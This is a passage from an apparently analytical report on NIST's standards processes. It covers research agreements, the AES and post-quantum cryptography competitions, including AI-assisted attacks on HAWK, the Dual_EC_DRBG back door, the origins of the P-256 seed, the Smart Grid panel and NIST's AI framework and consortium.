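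Neither the genome consortium nor the food consortium sets binding standards. The food consortium plans to propose tests to AOAC International or a similar body, which would put them through its own consensus process. Members supply the measurements that a standards committee needs, but the committee still has to decide what to require.

### Members under foreign control

Foreign companies can sign a CRADA. When choosing partners, a laboratory director must give preference to businesses located in the United States that agree to manufacture the resulting products substantially there. For a company under foreign control, the director must also consider whether the foreign country's government lets American organisations sign similar agreements. Neither factor is a legal condition of joining.

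The centre's agreement has each company tick boxes to certify where it is incorporated, whether a foreign company or government controls it and whether it manufactures in the United States. The company must report any changes within 30 days. If control passes to a foreign owner, or from one foreign owner to another, NIST may end the agreement immediately but does not have to.

Members must also obey export control laws. If the project creates technical data that those laws cover, a company may need a government licence before showing it to a foreign national, even one of its own engineers.

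The preference for American manufacturing has less effect on the centre's projects than on an ordinary CRADA, because NIST puts the inventions into the public domain, where foreign manufacturers may use them as freely as American ones.

Governments need other arrangements. NIST lets government agencies join its consortium on flow cytometry, a method of measuring cells, through a letter agreement or a memorandum of understanding. Under the food agreement, foreign governments may participate at NIST's discretion.

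### Competition law

Engineers from competing companies who meet every week could also discuss prices or agree to delay a product. Neither the centre's agreement nor the food agreement has a clause on competition law, and the CRADA statute gives members no exemption from it. The statute also leaves every agency's existing authority intact, so competition authorities keep their powers.

The form does reduce the danger in practice. Members work on what NIST calls "pre-competitive" needs, such as a shared test or a way to connect products, and they publish the results for companies outside the group. The ban on proprietary information also keeps members from sharing business plans with NIST.

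But the centre's ban applies to what a company and NIST tell each other, and does not expressly cover what two vendors tell each other while they connect their products. NIST used broader wording in its notice for the food consortium, under which nobody will share proprietary information as part of the consortium. Companies at the NCCoE still need their own lawyers to tell engineers what they may discuss, and NIST's presence would not make an unlawful agreement lawful.

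### What the agreement cannot make a company do

A company decides what to list as its contribution, and NIST may use only what it lists. The centre's agreement gives NIST no right to inspect the company's other products, read its internal test results or ask how often attackers have broken into its customers' networks. If the company knows of a problem that would change the design, NIST depends on the company to mention it, and the ban on proprietary information may give the company a reason not to.

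The agreement also does not require members to adopt the result. A vendor can spend four years helping to build a zero trust system and still use an older design in its own offices. It can also sell a product with weaker default settings than those in the guide. Any duty to follow the guide would have to come from outside the agreement.

NIST cannot make a company stay, either. The only penalty the agreement specifies is termination, and the company would then lose some publicity and the chance to influence the guide. That loss may matter a lot to a security vendor looking for government customers, but much less to a company that already has all the customers it can serve.

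NIST has some protection when a company leaves. The centre's agreement gives partners no right to review results before publication, whereas NIST's ordinary CRADA and the food agreement give them 30 days to do so. A vendor whose product performs badly in the laboratory can withdraw it after a month, but cannot block what NIST publishes about the work already done.

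## Cryptography competitions and the Smart Grid panel

When vendors join a project at the NCCoE, NIST promises not to reverse engineer their products. In NIST's cryptography competitions, by contrast, designers have to publish exactly how their designs work, and NIST invites everyone, including rival designers, to break them. NIST has also used a large standing panel to coordinate standards for the electricity grid. The competitions produced some of the most widely used standards NIST has issued, but its first batch of grid standards did not convince the regulator that could have adopted them.

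### How NIST chose a cipher

In January 1997 NIST announced that it wanted to replace the Data Encryption Standard (DES), a cipher from 1977. A cipher scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. DES keys had only 56 bits, so a fast enough machine could try them all. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built such a machine for less than $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours. Some cryptographers had also distrusted DES from the start, because the National Security Agency (NSA) had influenced IBM's design and the reasons for some choices stayed secret for years.

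NIST published the rules for the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES) competition in September 1997, before it saw any entries. A cipher had to work with keys of 128, 192 and 256 bits. Its designers had to explain it in full, supply working code and give up royalties if they won. NIST would judge security first, then cost, including speed and memory use, and then qualities such as simplicity.

Fifteen ciphers from around the world qualified, and NIST asked cryptographers everywhere to help analyse them (NIST 2001). At the first conference, in August 1998, Deutsche Telekom presented its cipher, Magenta, and rival designers found a weakness in it before the conference ended. After a second conference and a public comment period, NIST cut the list to five: MARS, RC6, Rijndael, Serpent and Twofish. Cryptographers then spent about another year attacking these five.

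Unlike the framework's workshops and the NCCoE's projects, the contest gave participants a reason to look for faults. A team improved its chances by showing that another team's cipher was weak. It had to publish the attack, so anyone, including NIST, could check it.

Attacks could eliminate a cipher, but they couldn't settle the choice among the five finalists, because NIST thought all of them were secure enough. Serpent had a wider safety margin than Rijndael, but Rijndael, by the Belgian cryptographers Joan Daemen and Vincent Rijmen, was faster in most software. NIST chose Rijndael in October 2000 without a vote and published its reasons, so people who preferred Serpent could see how NIST had made the choice even if they disagreed with it.

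The NSA took part openly this time. It tested how fast the finalists would run in hardware, and NIST published the report in May 2000, five months before choosing a winner, so outsiders could compare the NSA's figures with their own.

NIST also had users waiting for a new cipher. NIST's *The Advanced Encryption Standard* (1999) says the agency expected the government to use the cipher and the private sector to adopt it voluntarily. Federal agencies needed approved encryption for sensitive data, so companies that sold to them had to support it. Everyone else also needed a replacement for DES.

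### The post-quantum contest

A large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which computers use to agree on keys and check digital signatures. In December 2016 NIST asked for replacements that would resist quantum attacks. It avoided calling this a competition because it expected to choose several winners, but ran it much like one. In 2022 it opened a second call, for signatures alone. According to NIST (2025), it mainly wanted schemes that did not depend on structured lattices, the regular grids of points in many dimensions that most of its first choices relied on.

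| Stage | AES | Main post-quantum contest | Additional signatures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal call | September 1997 | December 2016 | September 2022 |
| Entries received | 21 | 82 | 50 |
| Accepted for round one | 15 | 69 | 40 |
| Left after later cuts | 5 | 26, then 15 | 14, then 9 |
| Chosen | 1 in 2000 | 4 in 2022 and 1 in 2025 | None yet |
| First standards | November 2001 | August 2024 | None yet |

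The main contest took almost eight years to produce its first three standards: ML-KEM for agreeing on keys, and ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures. NIST needed the time partly because attackers kept finding problems. In February 2022 Ward Beullens, a cryptographer at IBM, showed that he could recover a Rainbow key in a weekend on a laptop. Rainbow was one of the three remaining signature finalists.

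SIKE failed even later. It let two people agree on a secret by following hidden routes between elliptic curves, an idea mathematicians had studied since 2011. SIKE survived three rounds, and on 5 July 2022 NIST moved it into a fourth as a possible extra standard. Less than four weeks later, Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru of KU Leuven in Belgium published an attack that recovered a key in about an hour on a single processor core.

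Each SIKE user had to publish where the secret route sent certain points on a curve, because the other person needed this to complete the exchange. Castryck and Decru combined that information with a theorem from 1997 to work out the route. The theorem was older than SIKE, but few cryptographers knew the part of pure mathematics it came from.

NIST had not standardised SIKE, so the process did protect users. But the attack is also a warning against trusting years of review too much, because experts had looked at the scheme for more than a decade without seeing the problem. A sensible response is to avoid relying on a single mathematical idea, as NIST did in March 2025 when it chose HQC, which uses error-correcting codes, as a backup for the lattice-based ML-KEM.

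### An AI model among the attackers

NIST was still asking for attacks in December 2025, when Liu, a staff member, encouraged cryptographers to look for flaws in the remaining signature schemes and errors in their security proofs (*reminder about "Additional Digital Signatures for Post-Quantum Cryptography," round 2*, 2025). The following May, after 18 months of evaluation, NIST advanced nine schemes to the third round (*Nine Candidates Advance to the Third Round of the Additional Digital Signatures*, 2026). One was HAWK, whose designers included researchers at Leiden University and Centrum Wiskunde & Informatica in the Netherlands.

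In July 2026 the AI company Anthropic published an attack on HAWK that its model Claude Mythos Preview had found in about 60 hours for roughly $100,000. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) explains that the model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had used before. Researchers had already proved that such a symmetry would help an attacker, but did not know whether an attacker could find one in HAWK. The researcher who guided the model was not an expert in lattice cryptography.

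The attack cut the expected work of breaking the smallest version, which the designers had offered as a practice target, from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of about 67 million. The Hacker News (2026) reported that this took under four hours on a 96-core server. The two versions intended for real use remained impractical to break. HAWK's designers could have restored its strength by doubling its parameters, but it would then have been too slow or bulky to compete, because NIST required any new lattice signature to perform significantly better than the ones it had already chosen.

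The designers withdrew HAWK about 17 hours after the public announcement of the attack. Qtonic Quantum (2026), a security company, reported that an outside cryptographer had confirmed the attack within about five hours. The designers had more time to study it because Anthropic had sent it to them in June.

It helped that anyone could test the claim by checking whether the key the attack produces signs a message correctly. Mythos Preview's other main result, a faster attack on a weakened form of AES, was much harder to confirm. The model developed the idea in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it. This attack covers seven of the ten rounds of scrambling in AES-128 and requires about 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages, so it does not threaten AES-128 as it is used in practice.

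Researchers also keep attacking the finished standards. In November 2026 Anthropic published a method for attacking ML-KEM and ML-DSA with a quantum computer. *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say* (Martin, 2026) reports that a review group of cryptographers estimated the attack would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ operations. The group expected improvements but did not know whether they could ever make the attack practical. By then ML-KEM protected about 70% of the browser traffic reaching Cloudflare, a large internet company, usually alongside an older algorithm as a safeguard.

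### A standard with a back door

NIST did not hold a contest for Dual_EC_DRBG, a random number generator it standardised in June 2006. Computers need unpredictable numbers to make keys, and an attacker who can predict them does not have to break the cipher. The NSA had supplied Dual_EC_DRBG, which was much slower than the other three generators in the standard.

The generator used two fixed points on an elliptic curve, P and Q. At each step it took a secret number r, published most of the point rQ as its random output, and used rP to make its next secret. Seeing rQ should not help anyone find rP. But if whoever chose the points knew a number e for which P = eQ, they could multiply rQ by e to get e(rQ) = rP, which reveals the next secret and therefore all later output. The generator withheld 16 bits of rQ each time, but this left only 65,536 possibilities to try.

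Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, described this weakness publicly in August 2007. They could not prove that anyone knew e, because only the people who chose the points could have known it. NIST let users choose their own points but left the generator and the NSA's points in the standard.

In September 2013, while NIST was holding its Cybersecurity Framework workshops, newspapers reported on leaked documents indicating that the NSA had put a back door into a standard. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the random number generator in question, Dual_EC_DRBG. It removed the generator from its draft revision in April 2014 and completed the withdrawal in 2015. In *Cloud of suspicion lifted from NIST curves*, Cook (2026) treats the back door as established, as do many other cryptographers, though the NSA has never published the number that would prove it.

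NIST had published drafts of this standard too, so openness alone was not enough. No rival team had a reason to attack Dual_EC_DRBG before NIST approved it, and the NSA did not have to explain its choice of points. When outsiders found the problem, NIST did not act on it. Some users had readily adopted the generator. The security company RSA had made it the default in one of its products, and Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract to do so. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products.

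### What the 2014 review changed

NIST asked its Visiting Committee on Advanced Technology to review how the agency developed cryptographic standards. Congress had reserved most seats on this outside committee for industry. The committee brought in seven experts, including the internet pioneer Vint Cerf and Ron Rivest, a co-inventor of RSA encryption, and published its report in July 2014.

The committee concluded that NIST had relied too heavily on the NSA's expertise and had not properly followed up warnings about Dual_EC_DRBG. It recommended that NIST hire more cryptographers, explain its relationship with the NSA and be able to reject the NSA's advice. Federal law required NIST to keep consulting the NSA on information security standards. The NSA also employs many skilled cryptographers whose advice can improve a standard.

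In March 2016 NIST adopted written procedures for developing cryptographic standards. The procedures commit NIST to principles such as openness and technical merit, describe how it works with the NSA, and provide for public comment and later review. They make hidden influence harder, but NIST still needs staff who can do the mathematics themselves to judge whether a particular piece of advice is honest. NIST's recent staff losses make that judgment harder, and the NSA's influence matters again now that security agencies take part in testing AI models.

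### Where the curve seeds came from

The Dual_EC_DRBG affair also revived doubts about older NIST standards. In 2000, NIST had adopted a set of elliptic curves for digital signatures, and *Failures in NIST's ECC standards* (2016) attributes both the curves and the methods for using them to the NSA. One of the curves, P-256, came into everyday use in web security.

Each of the main curves has the form y² = x³ − 3x + b, where the arithmetic wraps around at a large prime number. As far as mathematicians know, the curve should be secure for nearly all values of b. The NSA derived b by putting a starting number, called a seed, through a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably. This prevented anyone from choosing b directly. But someone who knew of a secret class of weak curves could have tried a huge number of seeds until one produced such a curve.

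The NSA did not explain where it got the seeds. Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who had supplied them, later recalled hashing a humorous English sentence but could not remember which one. NIST had required all federal departments to use approved cryptography, and the curves were a central part of its standard. But Steve Weis, a security engineer, writes in *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters* that NIST told him in 2019 it had no documents matching his request about how the curves were chosen.

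Anthropic's *Claude reveals ECDSA curve origins* (2026) gave the explanation in October 2026. *What the solved NIST P-256 seed mystery means* (Owen, 2026) describes how an internal version of Claude found it. Earlier searchers had tried jokes about Solinas and his colleague. Claude instead guessed that the NSA had used an ordinary 1990s random number generator. In some of the seeds, the first bit of every 32-bit block was zero, a pattern that one common generator produces and that would occur by chance only once in 5,810 cases.

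Because this generator can also run backwards, Claude could recover its starting numbers, which were clock times between May 1997 and April 1998. For P-256, the time was 01:52:34 UTC on 16 August 1997, and the published seed was the 1,842nd the program tried.

Valsorda, a cryptography engineer who had offered a reward for the answer three years earlier, wrote his own version of the program and reproduced the result (*The NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty Has Been Claimed*, 2026). He calculates that the NSA could have chosen from only about 2³⁰ seeds (roughly a billion), even if it had picked the most convenient clock time in 1997 or 1998. The best-known theory of how it might have planted a weak curve needed about 2⁷⁰ seeds, so that theory is now ruled out, and a deliberate back door in the curves is much less plausible.

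For unknown reasons, the program passed over about half the seeds that would have produced acceptable curves. It skipped one such seed, the 876th, before reaching the one for P-256. Nobody knows the origin of one seed for another family of curves, or of most of the curves' base points, which users need to make their keys. But the number of skipped seeds is so small that a deliberate search is unlikely.

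The finding clears the NSA of one suspicion about the curves, but not of the suspicion about Dual_EC_DRBG. It also does not show that the curves are hard to break. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies had told the government but did not name the algorithms.

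Three days earlier, the NSA had asked operators of national security systems to look for several kinds of elliptic curve, including P-256, as part of a faster move to post-quantum cryptography. *An AI-found attack on lattice cryptography* (2026) reports that one cryptographer inferred that 256-bit curves were probably much weaker than people thought, while the security firm Bitsight read the list as an inventory. Both were guessing, because the companies had withheld their methods. Withholding them gives users time to switch, but until the companies publish, outsiders cannot check the claim as they checked the attack on HAWK.

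The NSA could have explained the curves in one paragraph in 2000. It did not, and suspicion held back their use for years. By the time Valsorda could recommend them over their main rival, NIST was already preparing to retire them.

### A panel for the electricity grid

In the Energy Independence and Security Act of 2007, Congress made NIST responsible for coordinating a framework of standards for the smart grid. A smart grid is an electricity network whose meters, substations and control centres exchange data, for example to locate a fault or reduce demand on a hot afternoon. A utility may buy its meters from one company and its billing software from another, so the products need common ways of communicating.

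The work became urgent in 2009, when Congress put about $4.5 billion into modernising the grid as part of its economic stimulus. Utilities were about to buy millions of meters that might not work with later equipment. NIST held workshops that spring and summer and published its first framework in January 2010. The framework listed 75 existing standards that were useful or might be, and set priorities for filling the gaps.

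In November 2009 NIST launched the Smart Grid Interoperability Panel to continue the work. By 2012 more than 700 organisations had joined. Each belonged to one of 22 categories, such as utilities, appliance makers, state regulators and consumers, and each category elected a representative to the governing board. This gave consumer groups a place they did not have in the Cybersecurity Framework's workshops, although it did not give them the staff or money of a large utility.

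The panel did not write standards itself. It worked in steps:

1. Members identified a missing or inadequate standard and wrote a plan for fixing it.
2. They asked an existing standards body to do the drafting.
3. The panel's specialists reviewed the result, including its cybersecurity.
4. Members voted on whether to add it to a public catalogue, which required 75% approval.

Because the panel voted on standards, a utility reading its catalogue knew that most voting members had accepted each one listed, though the listing did not oblige the utility to use it. NIST judged support for the Cybersecurity Framework itself, which did not let readers see agreement in this way.

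### The regulator says no

Congress also directed the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees interstate electricity transmission and wholesale markets, to begin a process for adopting the standards FERC thought necessary. FERC was to begin once it judged that NIST's work had produced "sufficient consensus".

In October 2010 NIST told FERC that five families of standards were ready for it to consider. They came from the International Electrotechnical Commission, an established standards body, and covered areas including automation in substations and communication between control centres. Utilities in several countries already used some of them.

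FERC asked for comments and held meetings with experts, many of whom opposed adoption. They worried about gaps in the standards' cybersecurity and about the effects of adopting them too early. It was also unclear what adoption would require, because the 2007 act did not itself make the standards mandatory. On 19 July 2011 FERC found insufficient consensus and closed the case. It encouraged companies to keep working through NIST and the panel.

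NIST selected the five families before the panel had its procedure for voting standards into the catalogue. A vote might have exposed the objections sooner or given NIST better evidence of support, but it would not necessarily have satisfied FERC. An engineer can agree that a standard is good enough to list and still oppose a federal rule based on it, especially if the rule might make existing equipment obsolete.

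The grid standards were also harder to test than a cipher. Engineers can check whether two devices exchange data correctly, but a laboratory test can't show whether a standard will suit thousands of utilities with equipment of different ages. No finding could settle the dispute the way breaking a cipher would, so FERC had to weigh opinions from companies that would bear the costs.

Even a favourable decision from FERC would have covered only part of the grid, because states oversee most local distribution and retail sales, which is where smart meters are used. In January 2011 the GAO found that FERC had not worked out with the other regulators how to monitor whether companies followed the voluntary standards.

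The panel had more success where someone wanted the result immediately. One of its plans led to a standard format for customers' energy-use data. The White House was pressing utilities to let customers download their own data, and in January 2012 two large California utilities began to offer these downloads under the name Green Button, without having to wait for FERC.

NIST handed the panel over to its members in 2013, as it once hoped to do with the Cybersecurity Framework. The panel became a private organisation that charged dues, and in 2017 it merged with the Smart Electric Power Alliance, an industry group.

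## What NIST reused for AI

NIST wrote its guidance on AI risk much as it wrote the Cybersecurity Framework, with a request for information, workshops and public drafts. Later, when it wanted companies and researchers to help it measure AI systems, it invited them to sign a consortium CRADA, as vendors do at the NCCoE. NIST could copy these procedures easily, but it had more difficulty finding material for them because AI had few established standards to cite and no obvious example system to build.

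### A second framework on the same plan

Congress called for the AI Risk Management Framework in the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020. NIST published its request for information on 29 July 2021 and held the first workshop that October. In December it asked for comments on its *AI Risk Management Framework Concept Paper* (2021), a short description of the document it intended to write. The plan had Profiles, Tiers and a Core of outcomes, and NIST described all three as similar to those of the Cybersecurity Framework. The new document would also be voluntary, list outcomes without prescribing methods, and use existing standards where possible. President Obama's 2013 order had set much the same criteria for the Cybersecurity Framework.

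Full drafts followed in March and August 2022, and NIST released version 1.0 on 26 January 2023, according to NIST's *AI RMF Development*. The AI framework covered all kinds of AI systems in every industry, while the Cybersecurity Framework was for critical infrastructure.

| | Cybersecurity Framework 1.0 | AI Risk Management Framework 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Who asked for it | The president, by executive order | Congress, by statute |
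| Time from RFI to publication | Just under 12 months | 18 months |
| Workshops | Five | Three |
| Functions | Identify, Protect, Detect, Respond, Recover | Govern, Map, Measure, Manage |
| Below the functions | Categories, subcategories, informative references | Categories, subcategories |
| Profiles | Yes | Yes |
| Tiers | Four | None |

The functions in the Cybersecurity Framework roughly follow the course of an attack, from knowing what equipment an organisation has to repairing the damage. The AI functions are more general. To map a risk, an organisation works out what a system is for, who will use it and what could go wrong. It then measures those risks as far as it can and manages them by deciding which to reduce, avoid or accept. Govern covers the policies and responsibilities behind these steps. General steps suit AI because a system can do harm without an attacker, for example by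 rejecting good job applicants while working as designed.

Mapping can also lead an organisation to conclude that it should not use AI for the task. The Cybersecurity Framework has no real counterpart to this, because a water utility has to protect the pumps it already has, even if it would not choose them again.

NIST listed the Govern function last in the AI framework's concept paper and March draft, but first in version 1.0. Thirteen months later, it added a Govern function to the Cybersecurity Framework. NIST may have made that change partly because of the AI framework, though a commenter had proposed a governance function for the Cybersecurity Framework years earlier.

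NIST left the Cybersecurity Framework's Tiers out of the first draft of its *AI Risk Management Framework* (March 2022), and offered to restore them if people thought they would help. Version 1.0 does not include them. This was probably a small loss, as users of the Cybersecurity Framework had used the Tiers less than any other part. NIST also wrote in the draft that nobody should use the framework to certify an AI system, so an organisation would again judge itself.

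Public comments raised more basic questions than in 2013, when staff could merge "security requirement" and "security control" because everyone knew roughly what both meant. For example, a commenter from Avanade, a consulting firm, objected that the March draft treated security and resilience as the same thing, called privacy a characteristic of a system rather than an outcome, and confused risk thresholds with the indicators checked against them. In version 1.0, NIST wrote "secure and resilient" and "privacy-enhanced", and replaced the passage on thresholds with one on risk tolerance. These changes fit the objections well, though other people may have made the same points.

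Even the definition of risk changed twice. In the concept paper, it covered both good and bad consequences. The March draft included only bad ones, and version 1.0 included both again.

### The missing references

The manager of the hypothetical water utility found six informative references for the device inventory in the Cybersecurity Framework. Suppose the manager now wants to buy an AI model that predicts which pump will fail next. One of the concept paper's sample categories would have the utility choose methods for measuring the model's risks, including how confident the utility can be in particular predictions. This advice is sensible, but the concept paper lists no standard beside it that explains which test to run or how many missed failures are too many.

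NIST did look for such standards. In the March draft, it asked whether the framework fitted those that IEEE and a joint ISO/IEC committee on AI had published or were developing, and which standards to add to a planned collection of sample practices. In August, a second draft, also titled *AI Risk Management Framework* (2022), described the standards landscape as "evolving rapidly". NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) acknowledged that there was no consensus on robust and verifiable ways to measure AI risk.

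Version 1.0 cites several ISO standards, but mainly for definitions of terms such as "risk management" and "social responsibility". A definition helps the utility and its supplier understand each other, but they still have to find a way to test the pump model.

NIST originally planned to make the sample practices the third part of the framework, but instead published a separate online Playbook. It planned to update the Playbook frequently, considering new comments twice a year, and expected to formally review the framework by 2028. It made sense to put the least settled advice where NIST could change it most easily. But the Playbook could not fully replace the informative references, which pointed to documents that committees had already debated and that many auditors and suppliers knew.

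NIST has since begun to help create the missing standards by writing "zero drafts", preliminary texts that it develops with outside contributors and plans to submit to private standards bodies. By March 2026 it had published outlines of two, one on testing AI systems and one on documenting datasets and models, according to NIST (2026). In 2013 NIST could refer companies to existing standards, but for AI it is preparing first drafts that a committee must revise and approve before anyone can cite them as standards.

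### The consortium's terms

On 30 October 2023, President Biden signed an executive order that gave NIST several new tasks on AI, including guidance on testing what AI systems can do. Three days later, NIST announced the AI safety consortium in the Federal Register. The notice, *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium* (2023), invited organisations to help develop a "new measurement science" for AI, particularly for the most advanced systems.

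Applicants had to state in a letter of interest what role they would play, what expertise they had, and which products, data or other resources they would use. NIST would choose among complete letters on a first-come, first-served basis, and each successful applicant would sign a consortium CRADA. The legal authority was the same section of the U.S. Code that the NCCoE relies on. The table compares the NCCoE's agreement with the terms NIST announced for the AI consortium.

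| Term | NCCoE | AI safety consortium |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | To build an example system that solves a particular security problem | To find reliable ways of measuring AI systems |
| Letter of interest | Names the product and the requirements it helps to meet | Describes the applicant's role, expertise and resources |
| Fee | None in the agreement | None in the notice |
| Proprietary information | Barred from letters and from exchanges with NIST | Barred from letters; the notice sets no rule for later work |
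| Inventions | Public domain | Left to the agreement |
| Publication | A guide that anyone can read | "Open and transparent" work, with no particular publication named |
| Termination | Either side may leave on 30 days' notice | Left to the agreement |
| Product promised | One practice guide | Nine broad tasks |

NIST offered the AI consortium's agreement template to qualifying applicants but did not print it in the notice. NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium FAQs* (2023) also refer readers to the agreement for the terms on intellectual property. Those terms may differ from the NCCoE's, because NIST does not use the same terms for every consortium. Its genome editing and food consortia both use CRADAs but differ on fees, and the food consortium lets members check results before publication.

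The rule on inventions could matter more for AI than the word "inventions" suggests, because an AI consortium is likely to produce test questions, datasets and software, which copyright often protects better than patents do. At the NCCoE, members give up patents and also copyright in what they write for the project, so anyone can reuse the guide. A similar rule for AI would let a small company use a jointly written test without paying, whereas the members who wrote it might otherwise be able to charge for it or restrict who could run it.

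Vendors at the NCCoE can show that two products work together without revealing how either works inside, but a developer that wants help measuring a dangerous ability in an unreleased model may have to reveal that the ability exists. NIST does this kind of confidential testing under separate agreements with a few developers, so the consortium did not have to provide for it.

### A sentence from the cybersecurity agreement

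One clause of the 2026 version of the AI agreement is public, because NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs* quote it as the approved statement for members who want to announce that they have joined. Both this statement and the one in the NCCoE's agreement begin with a blank for the member's name, followed by the consortium's name, its purpose and where to find out more. Both also include an identical sentence stating that NIST "does not evaluate commercial products" and does not endorse any that members use.

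This sentence suits the NCCoE's work, since NIST only needs to show there that products can work together. It is less suited to a consortium about evaluating AI, because members can help design a test for how often a model gives dangerous advice, but NIST cannot use the consortium to tell the public which company's model did worst. The sentence probably made it easier for competing developers to join, as it had for security vendors.

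The rules on publicity have become stricter. An NCCoE member may use the approved statement and refer to NIST's published reports, provided it does not imply an endorsement, but it needs permission for advertisements and products that use NIST's name. Under the amended AI agreement, a member may publicly say only the approved statement about the consortium, though it may repost NIST's own announcements. It must also send NIST the draft of any opinion article for clearance.

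This makes it harder for outsiders to learn about the work from anyone except NIST. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reported in May 2026 that NIST had not published records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. NIST had promised in 2023 that the work would be open and transparent. The NCCoE at least publishes its finished guides, so people who didn't attend its meetings can read the results.

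### What the familiar form gave NIST

Speed was the clearest benefit. NIST held an introductory workshop on 17 November, as announced (NIST, 2023), and allowed the consortium to begin work as early as 4 December. By 15 January, NIST had received more than 600 letters of interest. It published the first list of members on 7 February 2024, 14 weeks after the notice. NIST did not have to ask Congress for a new kind of contract, and its lawyers and technology partnerships office already knew how to run the existing kind.

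Applicants could also find out what they would be agreeing to. A company that had worked with the NCCoE would recognise the letter, the order of selection and the disclaimer. The consortium form gives members the same basic terms, which matters when a small research group has to sign alongside a company worth more than a trillion dollars.

NIST changed the entry procedure most by widening what counted as a contribution. NCCoE judges whether an applicant's technology fits a project's scope and technical requirements, so most organisations without a relevant product have little to offer. For AI, NIST accepted expertise in any of 17 areas, including economics, psychometrics (the science of measuring mental abilities) and how people interact with AI. Members could also contribute models, data, computing infrastructure or a room for a workshop. Organisations that could not legally sign a CRADA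 might join under another kind of agreement.

A university or civil society group could therefore join without building anything. The first member list from NIST (2024) includes Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Bank of America, American University's business school and, as a provisional member, a technology institute belonging to the AFL-CIO, the largest American federation of unions. NIST's account of who came to Pittsburgh in 2013 does not mention consumer or privacy groups. Users took part in the zero trust project mainly through meetings and comments, a less formal role than membership in the AI consortium.

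Only organisations may join the consortium, which excludes AI researchers with no institution. The Cybersecurity Framework's request for information was open to private individuals as well.

### What the form cost

The consortium had about 200 members at its launch and later grew to more than 280, nearly 12 times as many organisations as the zero trust project. NIST stopped accepting zero trust vendors in each category once it had enough, but the AI notice set no comparable limit on each kind of expertise. NIST had planned to accept letters continuously, but it closed applications after the first rush, probably because it had received more than it could handle.

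Every member also needs its own contract, which must name everyone who takes part, even informally. At the NCCoE, when a vendor replaces an engineer, both sides must sign an amendment. This is manageable with 24 vendors. In July 2026, NIST told members of the AI consortium that it would process changes to their project teams only after finishing a round of amendments for the whole membership. Until then, a newly hired expert could not take part.

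The mixed membership made it harder to agree on what to measure. Suppose a bank wants to know whether a model treats loan applicants fairly, a union wants to know how it affects working conditions, and a developer wants to know whether it could help someone make a toxin. These questions need different experts, data and tests, and an answer to one may be of no use to the members asking the others.

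An NCCoE project exposes disagreements among its members because the system they are building will not work until they connect their products. A list of best practices can contain two incompatible ideas without causing such a failure.

NIST gave the AI consortium nine tasks, including guidance on red-teaming (attacking models to find their faults), ways of authenticating digital content, and criteria for workforce skills. The notice has no schedule for them. At the NCCoE, NIST promises members a project schedule at the start and a published guide at the end, so Congress or a vendor can see when a project is late. The AI consortium could finish a useful test and still have most of its work to do, or meet for years without clearly failing.

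Asking such a group for guidance also carried a legal risk, since joint recommendations from 280 organisations could make the group look like a federal advisory committee. NIST could reduce that risk by asking members for individual advice and writing the guidance itself, but then it could not claim that they had all agreed on the result.

### What survived in 2026

On 29 May 2026, under a new administration, NIST renamed the group the NIST Artificial Intelligence Consortium and invited more organisations to apply. The notice, NIST (2026), kept the letter of interest, the consortium CRADA and the alternative for organisations that cannot sign one. NIST's announcement also kept the first-come, first-served rule, though NIST would now consider applications in batches, probably twice a year. The procedure was still standard. Two days earlier, NIST had published the notice for its food-testing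 consortium, which also accepts letters of interest on an ongoing basis.

In both 2023 and 2026, NIST wanted to identify "proven, scalable, and interoperable techniques and metrics", but it changed the end of the sentence, which gave the purpose. In 2023 the purpose was to promote the development and responsible use of "safe and trustworthy AI". In May 2026 it was to promote "the development and use of AI", and by October NIST had replaced "AI" with "super intelligence" on the application page.

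NIST's October page repeats the three questions from 2023, but NIST has changed the kinds of expertise it asks for. It kept ten of the original 17 areas, including measurement, governance, psychometrics and economic analysis, and added one on security vulnerabilities. It dropped the other seven: AI safety, trustworthy AI, responsible AI, red-teaming, human-AI teaming, fairness and socio-technical methods (used to study a technology together with the people who use it).

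The consortium's form survived because it does not depend on a particular aim. A letter of interest and a standard contract work equally well for a consortium on food contaminant measurement, AI safety or superintelligence. For the same reason, they gave members little control over the consortium's purpose. Existing members did not have to reapply, but NIST told them they must sign an amendment accepting the changes, which it can also require at the NCCoE. An organisation that had joined in 2024 to work on AI safety was therefore asked to accept a different purpose without a vote.

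## Few settled practices, weak measurements and little time

When NIST drafted the Cybersecurity Framework, companies already kept inventories, limited who could log in and planned how to restore damaged systems. Standards bodies had written down most of these practices, so NIST mainly had to sort them and settle on common names. It listed subjects with no shared practice, such as supply-chain risk, in the 2014 Roadmap. Much of frontier AI safety would belong on a similar list today, because researchers are still working out how to tell whether a model is dangerous.

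### Filling in the references

A line in the framework's style might read, "Dangerous capabilities are assessed before release." Before a hypothetical AI developer releases a model that is good at chemistry, one of its managers has to find out whether the model could help someone make a chemical weapon. The manager of the water utility found six documents to consult on device inventories. The developer's manager would find some useful material too, but little of it is finished.

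The manager first needs to know what to look for. NIST tests frontier models through the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which it called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation until autumn 2026. According to NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Update* (2026), the centre examines the models' cyber, chemical and biological capabilities. Under its original name, the U.S. AI Safety Institute, it also wrote *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), which is a second public draft. The first draft came out in July 2024, according to Akin Gump's *NIST Releases and Updates Five AI Resources* (2024), and comments on the second closed in March 2025, according to NIST's *Updated Guidelines for Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models*. NIST does not seem to have published a final version.

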